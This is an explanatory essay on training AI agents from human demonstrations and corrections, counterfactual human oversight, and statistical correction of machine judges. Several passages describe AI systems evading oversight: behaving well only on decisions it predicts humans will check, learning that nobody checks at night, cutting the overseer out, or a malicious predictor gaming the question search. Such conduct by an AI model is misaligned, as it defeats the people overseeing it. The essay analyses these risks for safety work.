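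The small test also limited the training data. To get a million examples from 2,000 people, Facebook would have needed 500 from each. This was possible, since a single conversation can contain several examples, but users could ask for almost anything, so many requests would have had few similar examples in the data. More users would have brought more data, but Facebook would have had to hire more trainers first.

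M is weak evidence about what stand-ins could achieve now. A current language model could handle many of M's requests with little or no task-specific data. But most of that ability would come from its general training, so it wouldn't support the original hope that recorded answers alone would make the trainers unnecessary.

### How small errors add up

A model that copies people well at each step can still fail a long task. Demonstrations mostly show the situations competent people get into. If the model clicks the wrong link, it may reach a page that no demonstrator visited. It then has no example to follow, so it is more likely to make another mistake and end up somewhere even less familiar.

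*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit on how much worse a model trained on a person's answers can do than that person. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. If the model's average error rate is ε in the situations that the person gets into, the model's expected total penalty exceeds the person's by at most T²ε.

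To see where the square comes from, suppose the model has the same chance ε of a slip at every step. The chance that its first slip comes at step t is at most ε, and that slip can spoil at most the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Adding this up over all steps gives

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

If the slips are concentrated at the start, each one can spoil nearly the whole task, which is why the general bound is T²ε.

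With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so it doesn't rule out a model that gets every step wrong. The middle column below shows the expected number of wrong steps in a less extreme case, where a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar situations and gets every step wrong after its first mistake.

| Steps in the task | Bound for plain imitation (T²ε) | Expected wrong steps if the model never recovers | One wrong step per slip (Tε) |
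|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |

### DAgger: corrections where the model goes wrong

The last column of the table is roughly what Ross and colleagues wanted to guarantee. Their method, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger, collects human answers in the situations that the model reaches:

1. A person performs the task, and the developer trains a model on the recording.
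2. The model performs the task. In some versions, the person controls a share of the steps.
3. For each situation that comes up, the person gives the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new model and returns to step 2.

A correction is a person's answer for a situation that the machine's own actions led to. With corrections, the bound on the extra cost over T steps with error rate ε becomes uTε, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. If u = 1, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds about one wrong step instead of up to 100.

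This guarantee requires the model to be capable of a low error rate ε, which is now measured in the situations the model itself reaches. That may be harder than copying a person in familiar situations, because the situations are more varied. The number of training rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to uT. Finally, mistakes have to be recoverable. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file in its first step, even an expert can't save the task, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to 100.

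Both bounds describe the worst case, so the figures of 100 and 1 don't mean that DAgger makes a model 100 times better. A model trained by plain imitation may well recover from a wrong click by going back a page.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a person supplying the correct steering. A kart can fall off the track, which floats in space. With plain imitation, more data didn't help, because the person's laps were very similar and didn't show how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., a planning program supplied the correct actions instead of a person. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so a model trained only on its runs often got stuck against one.

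Giving corrections is harder for people than giving demonstrations. In the racing game, the person has to steer while the model drives the kart, so they never see their steering take effect. In office software, they may have to read a long history before they can suggest a single click. Asking about only a small random sample of situations would reduce the total work, but each answer would still require the same reading.

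### OpenCUA: recording ordinary computer use

WebGPT's demonstrators had to work in a browser designed for a model. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) instead recorded people using their own computers normally and converted the recordings into a model's actions afterwards. The recording tool ran in the background and saved a video of the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, which is a structured description of the screen used by programs such as screen readers. Annotators checked each recording before uploading it and wrote down the goal of the task.

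More than 600 part-time annotators took part, including students, Prolific workers and staff of annotation companies. In six months, the team collected 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, with an average of 18.6 steps each. Annotation cost about $20,000, or less than a dollar per task.

A typical task produced thousands of mouse movements, clicks and key presses. The team wrote rules that reduced these to a dozen kinds of action. They merged single key presses into typed text, combined Ctrl and C into one shortcut, and kept only the start and end of each mouse path. This makes people's step counts easier to compare with a model's.

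They then paired each action with a screenshot. For a click, they used the last visibly different frame from before the mouse began to move. In the frame just before a click, the pointer is already on the right button, so a model trained on such frames could learn to click wherever the pointer is, which would be useless when it has to move the pointer itself.

Even so, when trained on screenshots and actions alone, the model completed only 4.4% of the 369 computer tasks in the OSWorld test. A recorded click shows where the person clicked but not why, and the same click may be right for one goal and wrong for another.

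The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write the missing reasoning, at about 60 cents per task. Claude compared the screenshots before and after each step and judged whether the step was correct and necessary. For good steps, it described what was on the screen, how the task was going and why the next action made sense. The team did not train the model to copy bad steps, but Claude could mention a mistake in its reasoning for later steps and explain how to fix it, so the team didn't require flawless demonstrations. In one comparison, the success rate rose from 11.5% with shorter, less reflective reasoning to 15.3% with this more reflective kind.

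Like DAgger, these examples teach a model to recover from mistakes, but the mistakes are people's, and a model makes different ones. Wang and colleagues report that models are still bad at noticing their own errors and often waste steps on repetitive loops. Claude wrote the reasoning in the examples as a plausible justification for what the annotator had already done, so the trained model imitates people's actions together with another model's explanation of them.

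The final models did far better than the ones they started from. These are results from 2025, with up to 100 steps per task, on a corrected version of OSWorld:

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the starting point for the largest model | 5.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |

Human demonstrations were only part of the training behind the 45.0%. OpenCUA-72B also trained on 8,000 runs in which OpenAI's o3 did the planning, and all the models trained on general text and images. But the human data clearly mattered. When the team increased the number of Windows and macOS recordings from 3,000 to 14,000, average performance across three tests more than doubled.

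Demonstrations can also teach a narrower skill, such as finding the right button or menu item. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 10,000 tasks and had annotators label nearly everything visible on 56,000 screenshots. They used the labels to train small models in this skill and left planning to o3. On the corrected OSWorld, o3 paired with a three-billion-parameter model did better than OpenCUA-72B. So people may not need to demonstrate planning if a capable model can already do it.

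### When a stronger model gives the corrections

In 2026, several groups revived DAgger for language-model agents, usually with a stronger model replacing the human expert. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small models to repair software, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the teacher or the student acted, but the teacher's choice was always the training target. The teacher acted often at first and less as training went on, so the student increasingly learned from situations its own actions had led to.

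| Student | Plain imitation | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 23.4% | 29.8% |

The figures are shares of 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The gains are about 20 more solved tasks for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one, so chance could explain part of them, especially for the smaller model. Li and colleagues also checked how closely the 4-billion-parameter student matched the teacher in situations that the student itself had reached. The match improved at first and then got worse with plain imitation, but it stayed close with DAgger, as the theory predicts.

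The teacher only needs to act briefly. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed teaching budget after an initial round of plain imitation. The student began a task, and the teacher took over at a random point for one step, for a few steps or until the end. On a set of command-line tasks, three steps of teaching beat the best result from full demonstrations by 5.4 points, at 83% lower cost. Three steps also beat one by 7.8 points. Continuing beyond one step makes sense partly because the teacher has to process the whole history before its first action, and further steps add little work. The same is probably true of people, who could do a few more steps once they have read what the agent did.

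Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, interrupt the student even less. The student finishes its attempt, the teacher replaces only the earliest wrong step, and the student continues from there. If the student now succeeds, this is some evidence that the correction was right. Human corrections could be checked the same way.

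The main advantage of a machine teacher is that it can give far more answers than a person can. Correcting 1,000 runs of 50 steps each takes 50,000 answers. At a minute per answer, a person would need more than 800 hours for one round of training. A model can produce the answers in parallel and in the format the student needs. Some training methods also use the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which people can't provide.

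Replacing human teachers with a model removes an independent source of knowledge. A machine teacher can pass on only what some model can already do, including its mistakes, so this method works best for making small models more like big ones. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. A machine teacher also adds no new evidence about what people want. If it consistently misinterprets an instruction, thousands of its corrections will train the student model to make the same mistake.

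### Iterated amplification

Without a stronger model, a developer could make the human teacher stronger. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 under the name iterated amplification. The model learns to imitate a person who has copies of the model as assistants:

1. A person receives a question that may be too hard for them, and splits it into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
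3. The person combines the replies into an answer.
4. The developer trains the model to give that answer directly, without the person or the subquestions.
5. The improved model supplies the assistants for the next round.

With five subquestions per question, Ought's creatine recipe needs seven calls to an agent for one level of splitting and 187 for three. If training worked perfectly, the model could give the seven-call answer in a single call after one round, and the 187-call answer in a single call after three. The person's task doesn't grow, because in each round they only split one question and combine five replies. A second model can learn to imitate the person's part, so people need to supply only some of the examples.

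Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program in the person's place. The model learned to solve them without seeing the correct answers to the full problems, and did about as well as a model trained on those answers. This shows that the training process can work when somebody knows how to split the problem, but the experiments did not test whether people can split the questions that matter most.

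The main disagreement is over whether work can be split into short, separate subquestions. A critic can argue that some work depends on an understanding that takes a person months to build and won't fit into such pieces. A supporter can reply that people do write down plans, evidence and partial results, and that good assistants would let them check each piece more thoroughly than they could alone. Errors are another difficulty. If each of the 187 calls is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and any single error spoils the result, the final answer is right only 15% of the time. To do better, the person has to notice wrong replies when combining them, for instance by asking the same thing in two ways.

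### What the model inherits

A model that imitates people is more likely to learn their consistent errors than their random ones. Suppose people answer a kind of question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are random slips. A model that always gives the most likely human answer could be right every time, because the slips don't follow a pattern it can learn. But if people consistently take sarcastic complaints literally, the literal reading is the most likely human answer, and the model learns it as if it were correct. More demonstrations from the same people would make the model repeat this mistake more consistently.

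Nakano and colleagues say that imitation alone might produce less noisy, and so somewhat better, answers than the demonstrators gave, but is unlikely to go far beyond human performance. OpenCUA's annotators may not have known the fastest way to do a task, such as a keyboard shortcut or a short script, so a model that copies them is unlikely to find it.

To go further, a model needs a training signal that can favour an answer no demonstrator gave. WebGPT got this signal from its raters. Lyu and colleagues add reinforcement learning, in which the student generates its own solutions and gets a reward if the final answer is correct. They start these attempts just before the step the student got wrong, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole task. A 7-billion-parameter student came close to its 72-billion-parameter teacher at using tools.

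The new signal also has weaknesses. WebGPT's raters judged answers partly by the sources they cited, which gave the model an incentive to pick quotations the raters would find convincing, even if the quotations did not represent the evidence fairly. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

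## Asking a person about a small share of decisions

A model that predicts people's answers well can act on its predictions and ask a person only occasionally. Paul Christiano describes such a system in *Human in counterfactual loop*, on Arbital. In more familiar arrangements, a system acts unsupervised, follows a person's instructions, or acts by itself while a person watches and can override it.

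One of Christiano's examples is a system that trades assets. A simple rule such as "buy anything that should be worth more tomorrow" will sometimes misfire, because the asset might be frozen or the purchase might be illegal. With a human in the counterfactual loop, each decision goes like this:

1. The system considers a purchase and flips a biased coin, which comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%.
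2. On heads, it sends the details to a person, who may reply long after the decision. On tails, it contacts nobody.
3. In both cases, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads.
4. It treats the prediction as if it were the person's feedback, and acts.
5. If the person was consulted, their real answer later helps train the predictor.

At this rate, the system consults a person about ten times in a million decisions. In the rest, it acts on its prediction of what the person would have said, which is why Christiano calls the loop counterfactual. It also acts on its prediction in the ten cases where it consults the person, so the person's real answer doesn't determine the outcome. The consultations can improve later decisions, but they don't stop the bad decisions they uncover.

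Christiano gives two reasons to keep asking people about some decisions. People who step in very rarely would forget what they were supposed to do, and the predictor needs data. A capable predictor may not need much, just as a person who has heard a colleague say "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess what the colleague would think of a plan to drop them. A weaker predictor needs people to answer more questions directly, but many similar systems can share the answers.

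### Does the system do as well as the person would?

Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, any failure either comes from a wrong prediction or would also have happened with the person in charge. If so, the system is nearly as safe as one that waits for a person for every decision, and it takes much less of the person's time.

This works only if the system cannot predict how the coin will land. If it could tell which decisions a person would check, it could predict well on those and badly on the others, and training would never correct it. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes choosing the cases to check after the system has decided. If the choice is also random, the checked cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. This is easy to get wrong. If people only review decisions made during office hours, for example, the system can learn that nobody checks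 its work at night.

The predictor also has to predict the person's answers well enough. Christiano points out that this never requires more than human ability, so a system with broadly human-level abilities should be able to do it. But predicting what someone would conclude after three hours of research may require doing much of that research, and a trading system may have only seconds to do it.

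Even perfect predictions reproduce the person's mistakes. The person sees the context the system supplies, so if it leaves out the fact that makes a purchase illegal, the person would approve the purchase and an accurate predictor would predict approval. A powerful system might also take actions that look harmless to a person but are not. These failures fall under Christiano's second cause, and the argument does not show that they are rare.

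Finally, the arrangement works only if the system cooperates. Christiano accepts that a flexible system trying to cut the person out would have many opportunities to do so, but says this is true of every form of oversight. He considers the predictor a minor addition to the things that can already go wrong, such as the communication channel or the person's understanding. That seems too generous, because the predictor guides all million decisions and the person sees only ten of them, whereas the answers of a person actually in the loop would guide them all.

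### Rare harms

Suppose one decision in 10,000 is bad. A million decisions then contain 100 bad ones, and the expected number that reach a person is 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001. A higher rate of consultation helps, but it soon becomes expensive:

| Share of decisions checked | Consultations per million | Expected bad decisions seen | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
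| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3% | 30,000 | 3 | 95% |

If a person is asked about 0.001% of decisions, they see on average one of every 100,000 bad decisions, however rare bad decisions are. If bad decisions are rarer, it takes longer for a person to see the first one.

The predictor may recognise many of the 100 bad decisions, since it can use other information about what people object to. But the consultations provide little evidence of whether it does. A predictor that is wrong a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of getting all ten answers right.

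For some harms, even one case is too many. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. There is no time to ask anyone while the car is moving, so people have to judge possible situations beforehand. A second AI system can search for situations in which the first one fails, and each failure becomes a training example. Christiano doesn't think this is enough on its own. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may try inputs the search missed, and that an intelligent system may behave well when it suspects it is in training.

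Researchers have also tried to estimate how often rare failures will happen. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), harmful outputs that rarely appear in tests of a "safe" model would often still occur at the scale of real use. Its method estimates their probability with far fewer samples than brute-force sampling, but it needs a deliberately unsafe model, and another model to recognise harmful outputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave per 100,000 turns, then compared the forecasts with real use. In six of nine categories, simulated deployment predicted the rates better than a set of challenging prompts did. The researchers corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

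### Asking when the system is unsure

A person's answers may be more useful if the system asks about the decisions it is most likely to get wrong. In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Christiano imagines a system that answers 100,000 questions a day and a person who has time to answer only one. A day goes badly if any of the system's answers is unacceptable.

He assumes that the predictor learns efficiently, meaning that over any series of questions with human answers, its total penalty exceeds that of a good enough predictor by at most ten bits. The penalty is again −log p, with logarithms to base 2. A bad day is one on which the expected excess over 100,000 questions totals at least one bit. A randomly chosen question accounts for only a hundred-thousandth of that on average, so the ten-bit limit allows up to 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years.

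Suppose the system keeps an explicit list of candidate predictors, and at least one in 1,000 is good enough. Christiano says that if the system asks the person about the question on which the candidates disagree most, standard techniques limit the number of bad days to 1,000. He doubts any method can do much better in the worst case. If 1,000 equally plausible candidates each make a single, different odd prediction, an answer may rule out only one of them.

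However, a neural network doesn't contain such a list. One can have the network flag questions it will answer badly, but some of these have answers that are just hard to predict, and it learns little when a person answers them. Christiano left the general problem open.

Searching for disagreement is also risky, because a malicious predictor could disagree on purpose about a strange question to get it in front of the person. A reply to Christiano, *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, therefore suggests taking questions only as they come up. If the predictors with good records agree, the system uses their answer, and if they disagree, it asks the person. *Reliable prediction*, also on Arbital, notes that guarantees for this kind of method are hard to extend beyond a small set of predictors or simple linear ones. The system also has to wait for the person's answer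 before it acts, so a disagreement at a bad moment causes a delay. The reply's partial solution is to look for disagreements about questions likely to come up soon, without searching so hard that a malicious predictor can exploit the search.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a version with formal guarantees. The system keeps several plausible models of the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model gives 70% to "buy" and 30% to "wait", and another gives 50% to each. The system buys with probability 50%, waits with probability 30%, and asks the person the remaining 20% of the time. It asks less often as the models' predictions converge. If an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, the theory also limits how likely it can be with the system acting. Unlike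 DAgger, the method doesn't need tasks that restart after a failure.

In their toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 simulated runs, no client quit, and the system consulted the agent an average of about 487 times per run. A client needed a recommendation in about 12,300 of each run's 32,768 time steps, so the system consulted the agent on about 4% of recommendations. The roughly 530,000 patterns of choices that the system considered included the agent's true pattern. The guarantees need an assumption of this kind, which is hard to verify for a real person.

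Cohen and colleagues report that similar ideas generally worked when other researchers tested them with ordinary learning systems. One system handed control to the person when several trained copies disagreed enough. Another kept requesting answers until its estimated error had fallen well below the level that triggered the first request. This required more answers in total but fewer interruptions.

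Asking a person only when the predictors disagree can't find mistakes that all the predictors share. If every copy learned from the same data that a certain kind of purchase is fine, they will agree, and the person won't be asked about it. A random sample of decisions will eventually include such a purchase. A sensible system would therefore ask a person when the predictors disagree and also check a random sample of the decisions on which they agree.

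### Time to think

Rare consultation lets people take much longer over each answer. Spending one minute on each of a million decisions would take a person about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work, while ten consultations of three hours each would take 30 hours. The person can look things up or talk to colleagues, and since the system doesn't wait for the answer, a group could deliberate for weeks. Christiano mentions a democracy in the loop as an extreme case.

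So the system may do better than a person who has to decide on the spot. To check this, Christiano suggests recording the circumstances of a decision, letting people deliberate about it at length, and seeing whether the system or a person under time pressure comes closer to their conclusion. If the system does, he argues, the objection to automating such decisions becomes much weaker.

Asking a person about only a small share of decisions requires a model that can predict the person's slow judgements, and examples of these take a long time to collect. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce the number needed by training mostly on people's quick answers. A doctor's guess after 30 seconds, for example, is some evidence of what the same doctor would think after a full examination.

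Volunteers in the study did two kinds of task. In the Fermi task, they estimated the probability that a comparison was true, such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg", without looking anything up. They answered within 15 seconds, then could revise their answer for another minute, and then for three more minutes. In the Politifact task, they judged statements by American politicians and journalists over periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and could search the web. The study collected 18,577 Fermi judgements from 619 people and 7,974 Politifact judgements from 594 people.

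The algorithms had to predict a particular person's slow answer to a particular question. To imitate a shortage of slow answers, Evans and colleagues hid most of them during training, leaving only 3% in the most extreme version. The table shows the mean squared error, for which lower is better:

| Prediction | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, with all the slow answers in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
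| Best algorithm, with 3% of them | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| People's average answer, given whether the statement is true | 0.111 | 0.112 |

Hiding nearly all the slow answers did little harm to the algorithms' predictions on Politifact, mainly because they were only slightly better than a constant guess to begin with. With all the data, the best algorithm's error was only 10% lower than that of a constant guess on Politifact, and 29% lower on Fermi. It was a simple method that ignored the wording of the question and who was answering.

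Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were a poor test of the idea. People's slow answers were more accurate than their quick ones, but by less than expected. The typical participant answered only five questions, so the researchers couldn't separate real differences between people from noise. There were also too few questions to train an algorithm to tell from a question's text whether people would find it hard. Ought, whose staff worked on the study, reported that two team members tried to predict the slow answers and did about as well as a simple model. Ought had spent about 400 hours of one researcher's time on the project, considered the scientific gain small, and put off further work.

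These results are weak evidence about present-day predictors, because a current language model can interpret a question that no person has answered before, which the algorithms of 2018 could not. But the last row of the table shows that even knowing whether every statement is true removes less than a fifth of the error. A good predictor would also have to predict where people go wrong, and their answers were probably partly noise. To make a new study more informative, Evans and colleagues recommend tasks in which each bit of extra work improves the answer, and answers that contain more information than a single probability.

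### Correcting a machine judge

Developers can also combine a few human answers with many machine predictions to measure how well an AI system performs. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 10,000 chatbot answers people would consider acceptable. A machine judge passes 92% of them. People check a random 200 and pass 85%, while the judge passes 92% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 7 points too high, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 92% − 7% = 85%.

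Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this method *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average, it amounts to a known technique from survey sampling, but they extended the approach to many other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients. In the general formula, f is the machine's answer, Y is the person's, N is the number of items with only a machine answer and n the number with both:

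estimate = (average of f over the N items) − (average of f − Y over the n items)

standard error = √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

In the example, the corrected estimate equals the human result, so the only possible benefit is precision. Suppose judge and person differ on 22 of the 200 answers, or 11%. The judge passes 18 that the person fails and fails 4 that the person passes. The variance of the difference is 0.11 − 0.07² ≈ 0.105, and the standard error is

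√(0.105/200 + 0.074/10,000) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. The 200 human answers alone give √(0.85 × 0.15/200) ≈ 2.5 points. The judge's 10,000 answers are therefore worth about 39 extra human ones. The gain depends on how closely the judge follows people from item to item:

| Items on which judge and person differ | Standard error | Human answers needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
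| 7% | 1.8 points | 383 |
| 11% | 2.3 points | 239 |
| 15% | 2.7 points | 174 |

In the last row, the estimate is worse with the judge than with the 200 human answers alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. A constant bias does no harm, so a judge that is always 7 points too generous, but whose errors are otherwise predictable, would be very useful.

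The people must check a random sample of the same kind of items, and the judge must not have learned from their answers. The correction applies only to the average. It can show that the judge passes too many answers but not which ones, so it can't replace a person's decision about a single answer. It also estimates what people would say, so if people share a bias, the corrected figure will contain it, however narrow the confidence interval.

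### How much human work it saves

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) found a limit that matters for testing new models. If answers are simply right or wrong and the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, an unbiased correction of this kind can help no more than doubling the number of human answers would, however many machine judgements are added. In their experiments, strong judges beat this limit only when they assessed much weaker models. They say that gains in earlier studies rarely exceeded 50%.

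High agreement between judge and person doesn't guarantee a gain. In the chatbot example, a judge that passed everything would agree with people 85% of the time and save no human work. An uncorrected judge can also reverse a ranking. If several models are right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions where the judge is wrong, the judge marks those extra right answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score. The limit doesn't apply to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, so judges may still save a lot of work there.

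Machine judgements also cost money. If each costs a hundredth as much as a human answer, the 10,000 in the example cost as much as 100 human answers. Spending the whole budget on 300 human answers would then have given a standard error of 2.1 points, better than the 2.3 from the combination. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derived how to divide a budget between the two. At these prices, and with 11% disagreement, their formula would send about a quarter of the items to people and lower the standard error to about 2.0 points for the same money.

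They also showed how to favor some items for checking without biasing the result. People are more likely to check an item if the judge is likely to be wrong about it, but every item has some chance of selection. Each correction then counts in inverse proportion to that chance. A correction to an item with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, to make up for the nine similar items that nobody checked. Selective checking helps most when some items are much harder for the judge than others and the judge's uncertainty shows which ones they are. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that poor estimates of uncertainty and a lack of initial data for tuning the method limit the gain in practice.

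*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies such corrections to ranking tasks, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares automatic measures by how much human work they save. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that language models tend to give uniform judgements and avoid extreme categories, so their uncorrected averages can mislead even when the sample is very large.

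When events are rare, small errors by the judge have a large effect on the measured rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a platform where one item in 1,000 breaks the rules. If a model finds 90% of these items but also wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true one. To correct this, people have to check many harmless items. In a sample of 4,000, the model would wrongly flag only about four, so the standard error of its estimated false-alarm rate would still be half the rate itself.

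## Using human runs to find faults and judge conduct

If a competent person given the same materials as a model also fails a task, researchers should check the task before they blame the model. The task may leave out an instruction, the environment may be broken, or the scorer may reject correct work. Human runs can also help locate the weak step in a program and show whether a model's behavior is unusual.

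### Is the task sound?

SpatialBench is a benchmark for agents that analyse where in a tissue particular genes are active. *SpatialBench* (2025) reports that the benchmark's developers checked the tasks by hand, inspected agents' attempts and told some agents to look for shortcuts. LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench* describes what happened when experts then tried to solve the tasks.

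Six experts attempted all 159 tasks, with the same task text, data, answer format and scorer as the agents. They solved 94, or 59%. Some of the failures came from haste, because the experts had to solve five or six tasks a day. LatchBio therefore gave the 65 failed tasks to other experts from a pool of 28, and mixed in ten already solved tasks as a control. The new experts solved 21 of the 65, and 8 of the 10 controls. LatchBio kept the 115 tasks that at least one expert had solved and dropped the other 44. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but their scores rose by 11.6 points on average.

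One failed attempt is weak evidence against a task, since experts failed two of the ten controls even though colleagues had already solved them. If experts solve 80% of sound tasks, the 21 successes suggest that about 26 of the 65 tasks were sound, so LatchBio probably dropped about five good ones. The true number may well be higher, because tasks that one expert has already failed are likely to be harder than the controls. The 80% figure is also uncertain, since it comes from only ten controls.

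The rise in scores implies that the models did about 42 points worse on the dropped tasks than on the others. The dropped tasks may have been faulty, but some may just have been hard. Keeping only tasks that experts have solved means the benchmark can't show whether a model can solve tasks that experts couldn't.

The experts' notes explained some of the mismatches. One task asked for correlations between neighbouring cells within an "appropriate radius", at two ages. The expert drew the intended biological conclusion but got correlations of 0.14 and 0.29, where the expected values were 0.32 and −0.17. The task left open the radius and several other choices that affect the numbers. In another task, the expert found a correlation of 0.85 between two genes, where the expected value was 0.62. Normalising the data differently changes this figure a lot but barely affects the conclusion, so the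 scorer's tolerance was too narrow. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) introduces a successor benchmark that scores conclusions instead of isolated numbers. The benchmark's developers again used expert attempts to test the tasks and the scoring.

A program that completes a task proves that the task is possible, but usually not that the instructions are sufficient. In *SCOPER*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) built 870 simulated household tasks for robot planners. A program that could read the simulator's hidden state completed them all, but it also knew the exact goals, whereas a planner has to work out from an instruction and some images which dishes are dirty. People solved 95.4% of the tasks, and when Wei and colleagues checked the human failures, they found no task that needed revision. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 42.1%. Without the human runs, a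 critic could have attributed much of that gap to unclear tasks.

### Faults that human attempts miss

A person passing a task doesn't show whether the scorer is too lenient, so somebody has to read the scorer to find out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes such a review of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers examined each one without having to solve it. They judged 249 to be broken, while a parallel review by AI agents with a human supervisor put the number at 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use it.

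In one task, the instructions asked for one space at the start of a line and the hidden tests required two. A competent programmer who followed the instructions would have failed, so a human run would probably have exposed the fault. But the engineers also found many tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

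Reviewing has its own weakness because the engineers saw the reference solution, and someone who knows the answer may find an instruction clearer than it is. The two methods are best at finding different faults, so a benchmark's developers would ideally use both.

A human run may not catch a fault that affects only the agent. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) discusses repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Claude Code crashed in some environments because a standard software package was missing. A person typing commands in the same environments might never have needed the package. The company Z.ai reported that repairs to the environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

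### Which step fails?

Even if the task is sound, the program may have a weak step. Suppose a program has three steps, which a model gets right 90%, 60% and 90% of the time. The developer sees only that the whole program succeeds about half the time. A person who is right 95% of the time can take over one step at a time, while the model does the rest.

| Who performs the steps | Calculation | Program succeeds |
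|---|---|---|
| The model performs all three | 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.90 | 49% |
| A person performs the first | 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 | 51% |
| A person performs the second | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 | 77% |

Replacing a step that has success rate p with a person who has success rate h multiplies the program's success rate by h/p. The improvement is therefore largest, and easiest to detect, at the weakest step. About 40 runs of each version are usually enough to detect a rise from 49% to 77%, but detecting a rise from 49% to 51% would take more than 5,000 of each (at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the rise).

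The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, that one failure spoils the result, and that the person's answer has the same form as the model's. These assumptions are often false for real programs.

The 28-point improvement assumes that the steps fail independently. Suppose instead that 40% of the inputs are hard, and that the model fails the second step on all of these and none of the others. It also fails each of the other two steps on a quarter of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. The three steps still have success rates of 90%, 60% and 90%, but the program now succeeds 60% of the time because the failures overlap. With a person at the second step, it succeeds about 78% of the time. The improvement is only 18 points because some inputs that the person gets right still fail at another step.

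A difference in form between the person's notes and the model's can hide the weak step. If the model handles its own terse notes well in the third step but gets only 70% right when it receives a person's longer prose, the program succeeds 60% of the time with a person at the second step, so the developer may conclude that the second step was only a minor problem. The second step can also look like a bigger problem than it is, because a person who sees where the program is heading may put the final answer into the notes and so do the third step's work as well.

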